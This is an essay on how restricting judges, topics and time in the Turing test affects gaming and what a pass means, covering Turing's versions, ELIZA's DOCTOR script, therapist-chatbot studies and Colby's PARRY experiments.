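# Restricting the judges, topics and time of the Turing test: whether it prevents gaming and what a pass then means

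## What the imitation game tests and which of its conditions can be restricted

The Turing test is a proposal for deciding whether a machine can think. People converse with the machine by text, without seeing it, and try to tell it from a human being. Alan Turing published the proposal in 1950 under the name of the imitation game. The judge asks the questions and gives the verdict, and the human witness is the hidden person against whom the machine competes. In Turing's game the judge could bring up almost anything. Nearly everyone who has held such a test has used a restricted test, which fixes a topic, bars some kinds of question, sets a time limit or limits who may judge.

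We need to ask both whether restricting the judges, topics and time can stop a machine from passing by tricks, and whether a pass under those restrictions still means anything about intelligence. The two questions are connected because a rule that excludes a trick can also exclude the question that would have exposed the machine. Turing's own work is only some help here, because he described the game three times and changed the conditions each time.

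### Turing's three versions

The earliest version of the imitation game was restricted to a single topic, chess, and a weak judge. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing imagined someone playing chess against an opponent in another room and trying to work out whether the opponent was a person or a chess program, whose written rules a helper followed by hand. Turing wanted the human players to be rather poor at chess. *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024) quotes his remark that this was an idealised form of "an experiment I have actually done", and his opinion that the player might find it "quite difficult to tell". Turing thought that whether a thing strikes people as intelligent depends as much on them as on the thing.

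In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) drops the chess he had used two years earlier and begins with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and a judge questions them in writing and must say which is which. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then asks whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in a 2004 collection, takes this to be a scoring rule under which the machine must fool the judge as often as the man does when he poses as a woman. Some readers have concluded that the machine must pass for a woman as well. Copeland thinks this unlikely, since later in the paper a man takes the woman's place and the machine only has to seem human. This later arrangement became the usual form of the test, in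 which the judge converses with one machine and one person and must say which is the person.

The third version comes from a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). A jury replaces the lone judge. Each juror questions one hidden party at a time and says whether it is a machine or a person, so this is a two-party test. The machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jury. Jurors judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden party really is a person. Turing included real people because a juror afraid of looking foolish could otherwise answer "machine" every time.

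*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gives two reasons why the three-party format is probably harder for the machine than the two-party format. The judge can compare the machine with an actual person, not just with an idea of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is a machine, and so cannot call everyone human or everyone a machine.

Turing himself restricted the game to text, because he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones and saw no point in penalising a machine for its looks or voice. In 1950 he specified "average" judges, and in a 1952 radio broadcast he said they "should not be expert about machines", a phrase that Gonçalves (2024) quotes from the script in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. Presumably he thought an expert might recognise signs of machinery that have nothing to do with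 thinking. He didn't limit the topics. He told the radio audience that a judge may ask "anything", as Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

Turing never said how long a game must last, whether its length must be fixed, or how many games or judges a verdict requires. The closest he came to specifying these conditions was a forecast in 1950 that computers would be good enough at the game in about fifty years that an average judge would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of picking the right party "after five minutes of questioning". The judge would then be wrong at least three times in ten, compared with five in ten by guessing. People still dispute whether he meant these figures as a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes whether machines would reach the figure from what anybody could conclude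 about their minds if they did, two questions that the dispute tends to confuse.

Turing does seem to have considered the five-minute game an easy one. In the broadcast, his colleague Max Newman asked when a machine would stand a chance with "no questions barred", and Turing answered that it would take at least 100 years, twice as long as he had forecast two years earlier, in 1950. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who edited an anthology on the test, also reads the 1950 forecast as being about a weaker test than the full one. That would make the two forecasts consistent, though Turing may just have grown more cautious.

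Of the possible restrictions, a ban on tricks has the least support in Turing's texts. In 1952 he said that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", and in 1950 he expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. Gonçalves disagrees, and points to a lecture of about 1951 in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form its makers had already chosen. From this and from Turing's hope that a machine would pick up human fallibility without special coaching, Gonçalves infers that no machine specially prepared for the test is a valid player, and hence that nobody has ever held a real Turing test. This goes further than the texts do, because the machine that makes deliberate mistakes in the 1950 paper is, in Turing's words, "programmed for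 playing the game". Turing plainly did want a machine that had learned most of what it knew. Pretence by such a machine would be a small addition to a large ability, but it becomes a problem when the machine has no such ability behind it.

Gonçalves suggests, more radically, that Turing was conducting a thought experiment and never meant to specify a practical one. The shifting versions of the game and its missing details fit this reading. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described", a sentence Gonçalves treats as rhetoric. Even if that is right, people have since run the tests, and we still have to decide how much their results show.

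### From passing to thinking

Shieber's anthology sets out the inference from a pass to intelligence as an argument, which Rapaport, in *The Turing Test*, a review of the book, reproduces. In slightly plainer words:

1. Human beings are intelligent.
2. The way human beings converse reveals their intelligence.
3. If a kind of behaviour can reveal intelligence, then anything whose behaviour of that kind is indistinguishable from an intelligent agent's is itself intelligent.
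4. Anything that passes the Turing test converses in a way that is indistinguishable from human conversation.

It follows that anything that passes is intelligent.

Philosophers have mostly attacked the third premise. Monkeys at typewriters might produce a brilliant conversation by luck, and Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table. Restrictions weaken the fourth premise and, less obviously, the second. They weaken the fourth because a machine that seems human to a lenient judge for five minutes on one subject may not converse like a human being for longer, or on other subjects, or in the view of a stricter judge. They weaken the second if the organisers choose a topic or a role in which people themselves talk by rote. The human witness then reveals little intelligence, and a machine can match the witness while revealing just as little.

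Copeland and Proudfoot both read Turing as offering a sufficient condition for thinking: whatever does well in the game thinks. They add that doing well is not necessary for thinking, since Turing admitted that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and fail. Copeland compares this to breathing unaided, which shows that a person is alive, though some living people cannot do it. On this reading, a machine that passes only a restricted game has not met Turing's condition, which was success in the unrestricted game.

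In 1976 the philosopher James Moor proposed a more modest reading, in which a pass is inductive evidence of intelligence, just as a long run of correct diagnoses is evidence that a doctor knows some medicine. The evidence can be strong or weak, and later evidence can overturn it. Douglas Stalker replied that a machine's success is better explained by its running a program, without thinking. Moor answered that the same reasoning would rule out human thought, because the workings of neurons could equally explain a person's conversation. That seems a good answer to Stalker, whose argument would count against any machine, whatever it did. It does not address more specific rival explanations, such as that the machine passed because the judges could ask about only one topic.

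Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, notes that philosophers generally reject the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet there is an overwhelming sense that an actual pass would be convincing. To reconcile these views, Shieber borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which a verifier sends a prover one challenge after another and finally accepts or rejects. The verifier is never certain, but the chance of having accepted a falsehood can be made very small. Moor's inductive evidence then resembles a statistical proof, whose strength depends on the challenges.

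This is why open topics matter on either reading. Turing wrote that the question and answer method seemed suitable for introducing "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His specimen questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. A sufficient condition needs this breadth because the claim is about human conversation in general, and breadth matters for evidence because the machine's makers cannot predict the next question.

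Turing also saw the value of follow-up questions. He compared the game, with the human witness left out, to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks why a line of Shakespeare compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The candidate answers that "spring" would not scan. The examiner then suggests "winter", which would scan, and goes on to ask about Mr Pickwick and Christmas. Each question depends on the last answer, so a candidate who had memorised remarks about the sonnet would soon run out of them.

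Daniel Dennett turned this observation into an argument in a 1985 essay, *Can Machines Think?* A conversation samples only a minute part of what a speaker can do, but Dennett argued that the game can still be trusted as a "quick probe". In one of his examples, the judge asks the hidden party to explain a joke and say whether anything in it is funny or sad. In the joke, a genie grants an Irishman two wishes. The man asks for a pint of Guinness, finds that the glass refills itself as he drinks, and uses his second wish to ask for another. A good answer draws on knowledge of wishes, drink, greed, national stereotypes and how jokes work, and nobody could have known beforehand that this knowledge would be needed. A few unrestricted questions can therefore reach a vast store of knowledge. Dennett assumed that nothing could answer them well without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent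 things.

Dennett recognised that the assumption fails if candidates can prepare for the specific things being tested. He illustrated this with a mock test for great cities. On a random day, a visitor must be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. The test works rather well because a city that has those things has many others. But a small town that knew the list could pass by hiring some musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. Dennett therefore defended Turing's game only in its unrestricted form. Announcing the topic in advance lets contestants prepare in the same way as the small town.

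### When the judge finds no difference

Even when judges can ask anything, a pass is ambiguous. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford point out that the imitation game is an experiment designed to detect no difference. Psychology students learn early not to design such experiments, because failing to find a difference may mean either that there is none or that the experimenter did not look hard enough. So if a machine reliably passes, either its intelligence is genuine or the judge "was not clever enough to ask sufficiently telling questions". Hayes and Ford give an example from the man-and-woman game, citing research that American women used a wider range of colour words than men. A judge who knew this could use the words crimson and scarlet to catch a man posing as a woman, whom a less informed judge would miss.

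Some critics object that Turing's conditions don't specify who the judge should be. This is not quite fair, because his 1950 paper refers to an "average" interrogator and his 1952 broadcast describes a jury of people who are not experts on machines, although the script of the broadcast was not published until 1999. But these descriptions strengthen the objection, since an average judge is less likely than an expert to know which questions would expose a machine.

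Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a program makes a slip that reveals it is a machine in one answer out of ten. If the judge notices every slip, the program has a 59% chance of getting through five questions undetected and a 12% chance of getting through twenty. If the judge notices only half the slips, its chance of getting through twenty rises to 36%. But if the rules limit the conversation to a subject on which the program never slips, no judge will detect it, however many questions they ask. The percentages are only illustrative, because they assume that slips are independent of one another and real slips are not. The result for the restricted subject doesn't depend on that assumption. More time can partly make up for a less observant judge, and a sharper judge for less time, but neither will expose a weakness that the permitted topic hides.

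Experimenters can check that their judges are able to tell at least a weak machine from a human. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in their three-party games. Judges picked it as the human 23% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were not just guessing and the rules did not hide every difference. This sensible precaution answers part of the objection, but it leaves open whether the same judges would have noticed a subtler failing than ELIZA's.

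Hayes and Ford's point applies to a program whose makers have not tried to game the test. The problem is worse when the makers know the rules and build for them. A test is gameable if a system can score better on it without gaining the ability its designers wanted to measure. For example, if judges may ask only about the hidden party's cat, a programmer can collect the three hundred most common questions about cats, write a charming answer to each, and add any missing ones after every contest. The program's score will rise from year to year, but it still won't be able to talk about dogs, and judges who keep to the rules will never find that out.

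The cat rule restricts the judge and lets the programmer know what to prepare, but some restrictions do neither. If programs in some contest had been getting by on changing the subject, a rule requiring the hidden parties to answer the question would prevent that and leave the judge as free as before.

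## DOCTOR, a program in a role that needs no knowledge

ELIZA, the simple chatbot that Jones and Bergen used to check their judges, convinced some of its first users that they were typing to a human. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. The conversations weren't set up as a Turing test, but they were still restricted, because users talked to ELIZA as a patient talks to a psychotherapist. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program in enough detail for us to distinguish its abilities from the effects of the setting.

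ELIZA is a general program for transforming sentences. It takes its keywords, patterns and replies from a separate file called a script, so the program itself contains nothing about psychotherapy. The DOCTOR script makes it respond roughly like a Rogerian therapist, a follower of the psychologist Carl Rogers who mostly reflects the patient's words back.

### How the program makes a reply

The program reads a message from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. As it reads, it swaps the pronouns: "my" becomes "your", "I" becomes "you" and "you" becomes "I". It works on only one phrase or sentence. If it reaches a comma or full stop after finding a keyword, it deletes everything that follows. If it has not found one yet, it deletes what came before.

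DOCTOR ranks its keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but a reply based on "I" would be dull, such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have someone in particular in mind, so he ranked "everybody" higher, and the program's reply is a question about who that person is.

Each keyword comes with a list of patterns, and each pattern with a list of reply templates. A pattern cuts the sentence into numbered pieces, and a template specifies which piece to reuse. Weizenbaum traces the sentence "You are very helpful" through the program:

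1. The program finds the keyword "you" and replaces it with "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first pattern for "you", which requires the words "I remind you of". The sentence lacks them, so the pattern fails.
3. It tries the second pattern, which requires "I", then "are", with any number of other words around them. This fits, and the sentence falls into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
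4. It takes the first template for that pattern, "What makes you think I am", and adds the fourth piece.
5. It prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next sentence that fits the pattern gets the next template, "Does it please you to believe I am", and the program returns to the first only after it has used all four. The program doesn't use the meaning of "very helpful", so it would reply just as grammatically to "You are made of cheese".

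If a message contains no keyword, the program usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I am not sure I understand you fully". Sometimes it prints a reply it stored earlier instead. It makes and stores one of these extra replies whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a message. In Weizenbaum's specimen conversation, the user types early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ...". The program used this stored reply because it had found no keyword in her message, though the reply looks like a therapist's insight. Programmers later reused tricks of this kind in contests.

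In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum pointed out that each of the other replies in the conversation depends only on the message just before it, so any continuity a reader finds there is an illusion. The conversation does seem to be genuine output, since *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the restored original code reproduced the published dialogue except in two places.

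### Why a therapist

Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it leaves the psychiatrist "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume that he has some purpose in asking, rather than that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that it is the patient who makes this assumption, whether or not it is true. The role's great advantage for the programmer was that he did not have to store information about the world.

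Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum never meant to build a chatbot. He meant ELIZA to be a platform for research into how people and machines communicate and misinterpret each other, Shrager says, and the story that it was designed to caricature a therapist came later. Shrager may well be right about ELIZA's purpose, but Weizenbaum's 1966 paper already explains why he chose the therapy setting.

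We can work out from the published script what happens when a user asks for a fact. If the user types "What is the capital of France", the program finds the keyword "what", whose only pattern fits any sentence, and prints "Why do you ask", the first of nine stock replies. Questions with "how" and "when" draw on the same list. If the user then asks how far away the moon is, the program prints "Does that question interest you", and if the user next asks when the war ended, it prints "What is it you really want to know". After the ninth reply, the program returns to the first.

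The first of these is an ordinary remark from a therapist but an evasion from anyone else, and by the third a judge would have good reason to suspect a machine. But if the rules required the human witness to play a therapist too, the witness could decline to name the capital in much the same words, and the judge could no longer use the question to tell the human from the program.

Few such questions should have come up in practice, because Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. When users did step out, he found it "remarkable how quickly" the replies deteriorated.

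### Users who were not judges

Weizenbaum's evidence about people's reactions is thin. In 1966 he wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and called this "a striking form of Turing's test". He did not say how many subjects or what he had told them, and he then asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous. In 1967 he added a story about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

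In Weizenbaum's own account, the secretary knew that she was talking to a machine. The story grew in a later retelling, where she is outraged at the invasion of her privacy when he mentions that he can read the logs of every conversation, and the moral is that a very simple program can deceive a naive user. But she may have wanted privacy for what she typed, regardless of what answered it.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feelings that it does not have. The term covers both the users who took ELIZA for a person and those who, like the secretary, knew it was a program and confided in it anyway. Only the first group bears on the Turing test, and even they were not judges, who know that one of the hidden parties may be a machine and look for ways to expose it. ELIZA's users also had no human witness to compare it with, and they had agreed to play a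 part that suited the program.

This matters because, as Weizenbaum explained, people in ordinary conversation make generous assumptions about their partner and defend them. They find a sensible reading for an odd reply, and may even think better of the partner for it. They give up their assumptions only when the excuses become too large or contradict one another. A judge has the opposite motive and can treat the first odd reply as evidence that the partner is a machine. This probably explains much of why ELIZA could convince people in the 1960s but did badly against the judges in Jones and Bergen's games.

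Weizenbaum wrote the 1966 paper to dispel ELIZA's magic, so that a reader would think "I could have written that". He did not claim that the program understood anything. He thought it showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and he saw a danger in this because people were increasingly relying on computer output for important decisions. For him, the crucial test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, not just keep a conversation going. ELIZA could hardly draw such conclusions, because it threw away nearly everything the user typed. It also concealed its failures to understand, whereas a useful program would have to reveal them so that the user could supply what was missing.

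Weizenbaum conceded that the script contains a little knowledge. The rule for "everybody" is based on a hypothesis about how people talk. But he supplied the hypothesis, and the program could not revise it or apply it to anything else.

### The same role with language models

Language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, now play the therapist. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared replies to 18 short scenes from couple therapy by ChatGPT 4.0 and 13 professionals, most of them clinical psychologists. Each professional answered nine scenes and knew they were competing with ChatGPT. ChatGPT received a long prompt describing what good therapists do. The professionals then voted for the best of each other's replies, and the research team voted for the best of ChatGPT's. For each scene, 830 American adults saw one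 of the two winning replies, assigned at random, and guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it.

Readers were right about 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's. This means they answered "therapist" for 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 48.8% of ChatGPT's, and the difference of about seven percentage points measures how well they told the two apart. Hatch and colleagues instead stress how small the five-point gap is between the two accuracy rates, which only compares how accurate readers were about each kind of author. The seven-point difference is also small, though with thousands of guesses it is not luck. It varied a great deal between scenes. In one, readers took the therapist's reply for human 78% of the time and ChatGPT's 45%. In another, the figures were 33% and 51%, so ChatGPT seemed more human than the therapist.

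Readers also rated the replies for qualities such as empathy, and ChatGPT's averaged 27.7 out of 35 against 26.1 for the therapists'. Ratings differed more by who readers thought had written a reply than by who actually had. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8. Hatch and colleagues interpret this as a bias against machines. But the experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, so it is equally possible that readers who disliked a reply concluded that a machine had written it.

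ChatGPT's task here was much harder than DOCTOR's. The readers knew that a machine might be the author, and each reply had to suit a particular quarrel and compare well with a professional's best effort. Turning the patient's sentence round would not have been enough. But the readers could not ask anything, whereas DOCTOR's users could have typed a question about France if they had ignored their instructions. The experiment also did not include a weak program such as ELIZA, so we don't know how poor a reply had to be before these readers noticed.

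Experts who read whole transcripts have not done better. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. They marked 51% of the human therapists' transcripts as AI, compared with 57% and 60% for two Google models. Their overall accuracy was 56%, but they could have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time, because two-thirds of the transcripts came from models. The experts barely agreed with each other, and they may have missed a difference between the therapists and the models, a risk Hayes and Ford warned of.

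For *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026) spent two and a half months preparing a version of ChatGPT for family therapy, and a volunteer then talked to it live for an hour about her relationship. The researchers removed two sentences that made it obvious that the therapist was a chatbot, then gave the transcript to 12 experienced supervisors without mentioning AI. One supervisor identified the therapist as AI, and ten of the other eleven guessed that the therapist had no more than 500 hours of practice. The supervisors complained that the therapist rushed the client, but the client, who knew it was a chatbot, gave it the highest mark for satisfaction.

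These supervisors were looking for faults and found plenty, but like Weizenbaum's users, they were not looking for a machine. They put the faults down to inexperience, because some human therapists are beginners. So the therapist's role still excuses weak answers, though here it excuses clumsy therapy rather than complete ignorance.

The best evidence on whether the replies help patients is a trial by Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. They randomly assigned 263 adults to six groups. Four groups took a nine-week online course with written feedback, either from a human therapist or from a language model whose messages a psychologist checked. Two of these four groups were told the wrong source. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was put on a waiting list. At the end,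 patients with AI feedback scored an estimated 1.15 points worse on a 68-point anxiety scale than those with human feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 worse. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a deficit of up to 3.32 points. Because the interval extends beyond that limit, the trial did not establish that the AI feedback was as good.

More importantly, the trial found that patients who received no feedback improved about as much as those who did. Fewer than half of them completed the final questionnaire, so the comparison is weak. But if a human therapist's messages add little to this course, a program can match their effect without doing much.

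The patients were not wholly deceived, either. Those told that a person wrote their feedback rated its source 58 on average when this was true and 35 when it was false, on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). These averages come from only 46 people, whose answers varied widely. Still, the difference suggests that weeks of correspondence may reveal something that a single reply does not.

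Real therapy also makes demands that none of these comparisons tested. As *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* points out, therapists have to deal with unclear diagnoses and with patients in acute crisis, some of them suicidal. Although a therapist can pretend to know nothing about boats, they can't do the same about the risk of suicide. ChatGPT has far more knowledge than DOCTOR had, but we know this mainly because people can ask it about anything, which the readers in these studies could not do.

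## PARRY, one topic judged by experts from transcripts

A few years after DOCTOR imitated a therapist, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist in Stanford University's computer science department, created a program that imitated a patient. The program, PARRY, answers as a man with paranoia would in his first interview at a psychiatric hospital. Colby asked psychiatrists and computer scientists to read two interviews and say which was with a real patient. Both groups did about as well as guessing.

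Colby was more interested in a theory of paranoia than in a chatbot. In *Artificial Paranoia*, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) describe paranoid thought as governed by false beliefs that other people mean harm. They wrote PARRY to show how someone in that state might interpret and respond to an interviewer's remarks. PARRY therefore does more than DOCTOR between reading a sentence and printing a reply.

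### How PARRY chose a reply

PARRY's imaginary patient is 28, single, and works as a post office clerk. He likes horse racing, and once beat up a bookmaker who had not paid him. Later he remembered that bookmakers have friends in the underworld, and he now fears their revenge. He is touchy about his looks, his family, his religion, his education and sex. The program has a weak version, in which he is only suspicious, and a strong version, in which he also has delusions about the Mafia.

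The program records the patient's fear, anger and mistrust as three numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 20. It searches each of the interviewer's sentences for stored words and phrases and classifies the sentence as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) give the examples of a question about the patient's sex life, which counts as an implied insult and raises anger, and a mention of electric shock, which counts as a physical threat and raises fear. Both also raise mistrust.

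The size of a rise depends on how upset the patient already is. For fear and anger the rule is

new level = old level + *r* × (20 − old level),

where *r* is larger for a worse provocation. Suppose, to pick a number, that an insult has an *r* of 0.4. The first such insult takes anger from 0 to 8, and a second one immediately afterwards takes it to 12.8. If nothing else upsets the patient, anger falls by 1 after each exchange, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05. The anger from one insult would be gone after eight exchanges, whereas the same amount of fear would take about 27. Each upset also raises the level below which mistrust cannot fall, so a patient whom the interviewer has once frightened or angered ends the interview less trusting than he began it.

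These levels determine the kind of reply. If fear is high, PARRY questions the interviewer's motives, and in extreme cases it ends the interview. If anger is high and fear is not, it prints something hostile. Otherwise it tries to answer. Nearly all the replies are complete sentences that Colby's group wrote in advance.

In one of the interviews they published, the weak version has just explained that people stare at him, perhaps because they don't like the way he looks. The interviewer asks, "Do you look unusual in some way?" The program deals with the question as follows:

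1. It looks for a suggestion that the patient is mentally ill, and then for a reference to the Mafia. It finds neither.
2. It looks for a sensitive subject and finds the patient's appearance. The question is about him directly, which makes it more provoking.
3. It raises anger and mistrust, which have been at their low starting levels.
4. It passes over the question and selects a reply that challenges the interviewer's motive.
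5. It prints "Why are you interested in my looks?"

Four exchanges later, most of the anger has subsided.

PARRY interpreted this question well enough to print an offended reply. Often it could not interpret the input at all, and it then fell back on a stored chain of topics that led from horse racing and bookmakers to gangsters and finally the Mafia, with prepared remarks about each. When an interviewer asked PARRY whether the bookmaker had got even with him, the program could not interpret the sentence, so it moved along the chain and printed "No one has any power over gangsters". A reader would probably take this for a gloomy and evasive answer.

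Colby and colleagues openly acknowledged that the role suited the technique well. They wrote that people in a paranoid state tend to seize on a threatening word and ignore its context, which is "of obvious advantage to a program which relies on key-word understanding". A patient with a one-track mind can also plausibly keep returning to his own subject. Shieber later used the name "PARRY's finesse" for this choice of a role in which poor answers count as in character.

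DOCTOR's role excused its ignorance, and PARRY's also excused irrelevance and bad temper. Bad temper can help a program even without a role that explains it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

### Interviewers who did not know about the program

In Turing's game, the judge both asks the questions and decides which party is human. Colby gave these jobs to different people. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes how eight experienced psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY by teletype. Half started with the patient and half with the program. The psychiatrists rated how paranoid each answer was, from 0 to 9, and explained their ratings aloud on tape.

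Colby's group told the interviewers that they would be talking to hospital patients and that the teletypes were there to remove cues such as tone of voice. The group did not mention a program until both interviews were over, although some of the psychiatrists suspected one. Colby's group had found that people who know about a program ask questions designed to detect it. The 1972 report says they did this "to avoid the asking of irrelevant questions".

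This was reasonable for Colby's purpose, because asking PARRY to multiply two numbers shows little about how well it imitates paranoia. But a question that is irrelevant to a diagnosis may let a judge tell a machine from a person, and Turing's sample questions included an addition problem.

Some other arrangements also helped PARRY. Sylvia Weber, one of PARRY's authors, read the interviewers' messages and corrected any misspellings before the program received them. The interviewers could type only one sentence at a time. A computer stored each message and printed it at a steady speed, which hid both parties' pauses and any typing errors in progress. The patients had no one to correct the messages they read. There were also few of them. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter by Colby, mentions three, one of whom took part six times, so PARRY was compared largely with one person.

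The taped comments are the best evidence of how the role affected the interviewers. After PARRY brought up the underworld, one psychiatrist typed "How do you mean?" and received "Shouldn't I be?", which didn't answer the question. The psychiatrist blamed the question, remarking that it "didn't work too well". When asked why it had mentioned the underworld, PARRY asked what information the psychiatrist had on it, and the psychiatrist commented that such evasiveness is common with paranoia.

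Two exchanges later the same interviewer received "No one has any power over gangsters", a sentence PARRY had printed earlier because it had recognized nothing in the input. The psychiatrist noticed that it did not follow from the question and suggested that the patient had become too defensive about the underworld to answer directly. Psychiatrists learn to look for meaning in strange answers, and this one found an explanation for what was quite possibly a failure of keyword matching.

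Even the interviewers who took PARRY's language problems seriously had no reason to suspect it was a machine. Of the 25 psychiatrists who interviewed it in informal trials before the experiment, 23 considered it paranoid and the other two diagnosed brain damage.

Colby's group also mailed transcripts to 105 psychiatrists, who did not know about the program either, and 33 returned ratings. These ratings and those of the eight interviewers gave 41 comparisons between PARRY and a paranoid patient. PARRY received the higher overall rating for paranoia in 15 of them, the patient in 20, and six were ties. Colby and colleagues took the nearly even split as evidence that PARRY was a good simulation.

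Leaving out ties, psychiatrists rated the strong version of the program more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 13 comparisons, and the weak version less paranoid in 18 of 22. The overall split was nearly even because these differences offset each other. Colby and colleagues reasonably reported the difference between versions as a success, since it meant they could control how paranoid the program seemed. But it is hard to use the same ratings to argue that psychiatrists could not tell the program's paranoia from the real thing.

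### The 1972 test and its missing power

None of these psychiatrists had been asked to find a machine. Colby and Hilf gave judges that task in a test they reported in 1972. They took pairs of transcripts from the eight psychiatrists' interviews, each pair containing one psychiatrist's interviews with a patient and with PARRY. They sent the pairs to 100 randomly chosen American psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the computer model. Forty-one replied, and 21 of them (51%) were right.

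Psychiatrists know patients but may not know programs, so Colby and Hilf also sent the same pairs to 100 randomly chosen members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Sixty-seven replied, and 32 of them (48%) were right. Colby and Hilf concluded that expert judges of either kind "could not distinguish" the program from a patient.

This claim is stronger than the data support. Colby and Hilf's own 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from 35.9% to 66.5%, so psychiatrists in general could be right about two times out of three, which would be a real but modest ability to tell the difference.

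We can also work out how good the psychiatrists would have had to be for the test to have a decent chance of noticing. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect, and they usually count a result as significant if guessing would produce one at least as far from 50% less than 5% of the time. With 41 judges, the calculation is roughly this:

1. If everyone guesses, the share of right answers averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 41), or 7.8 percentage points.
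2. A significant result must be 1.96 standard deviations above 50%, which is about 65.3%, or 27 right answers out of 41.
3. For the share of right answers to exceed 65.3% in four tests out of five, the judges' true accuracy must be higher still, by 0.84 of a standard deviation. Near 71% accuracy a standard deviation is 7.1 points, so the extra margin is about 6 points.
4. The true accuracy must therefore be about 71%.

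If psychiatrists could really pick out the program 60% or 65% of the time, this test would probably have missed it. The accuracy needed for the test to detect such an ability is about 67% for the 67 computer scientists and about 63% for the two groups combined, in which 53 of 108 judges were right.

Even these figures slightly overstate the strength of the test, because they treat each judge as an independent trial, although the judges shared at most eight pairs of transcripts. If one patient happened to write mechanically, everyone who received that patient's transcript could be misled, and recruiting more readers would not correct the error. Most of the psychiatrists also did not reply, and those who did may not have been typical.

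Still, the result suggests that the experts found no obvious sign of a machine in the transcripts, or did not recognise it as one. If they had, nearly all of them would have been right, and the test was easily large enough to show that. Whether this is to PARRY's credit depends on what else could have fooled them.

### A program that ignored the questions

*Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes a second program, random PARRY, which printed sentences from PARRY's stock in random order, whatever the interviewer typed. No simulated fear, anger or mistrust influenced the choice. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. Colby and Hilf paired the transcripts with interviews of patients and sent them to 200 more psychiatrists. Sixty-nine answered the question of which was the machine, and 34 of them (49%) were right.

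Random PARRY, which could not follow a conversation, did as well as PARRY, so PARRY's success in 1972 is no evidence that PARRY could follow one. Colby accepted this in *Validation*, writing that when a poor model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak". Jones and Bergen later took the same precaution by including ELIZA in their games. Their judges mostly caught ELIZA, whereas Colby's judges did not catch random PARRY.

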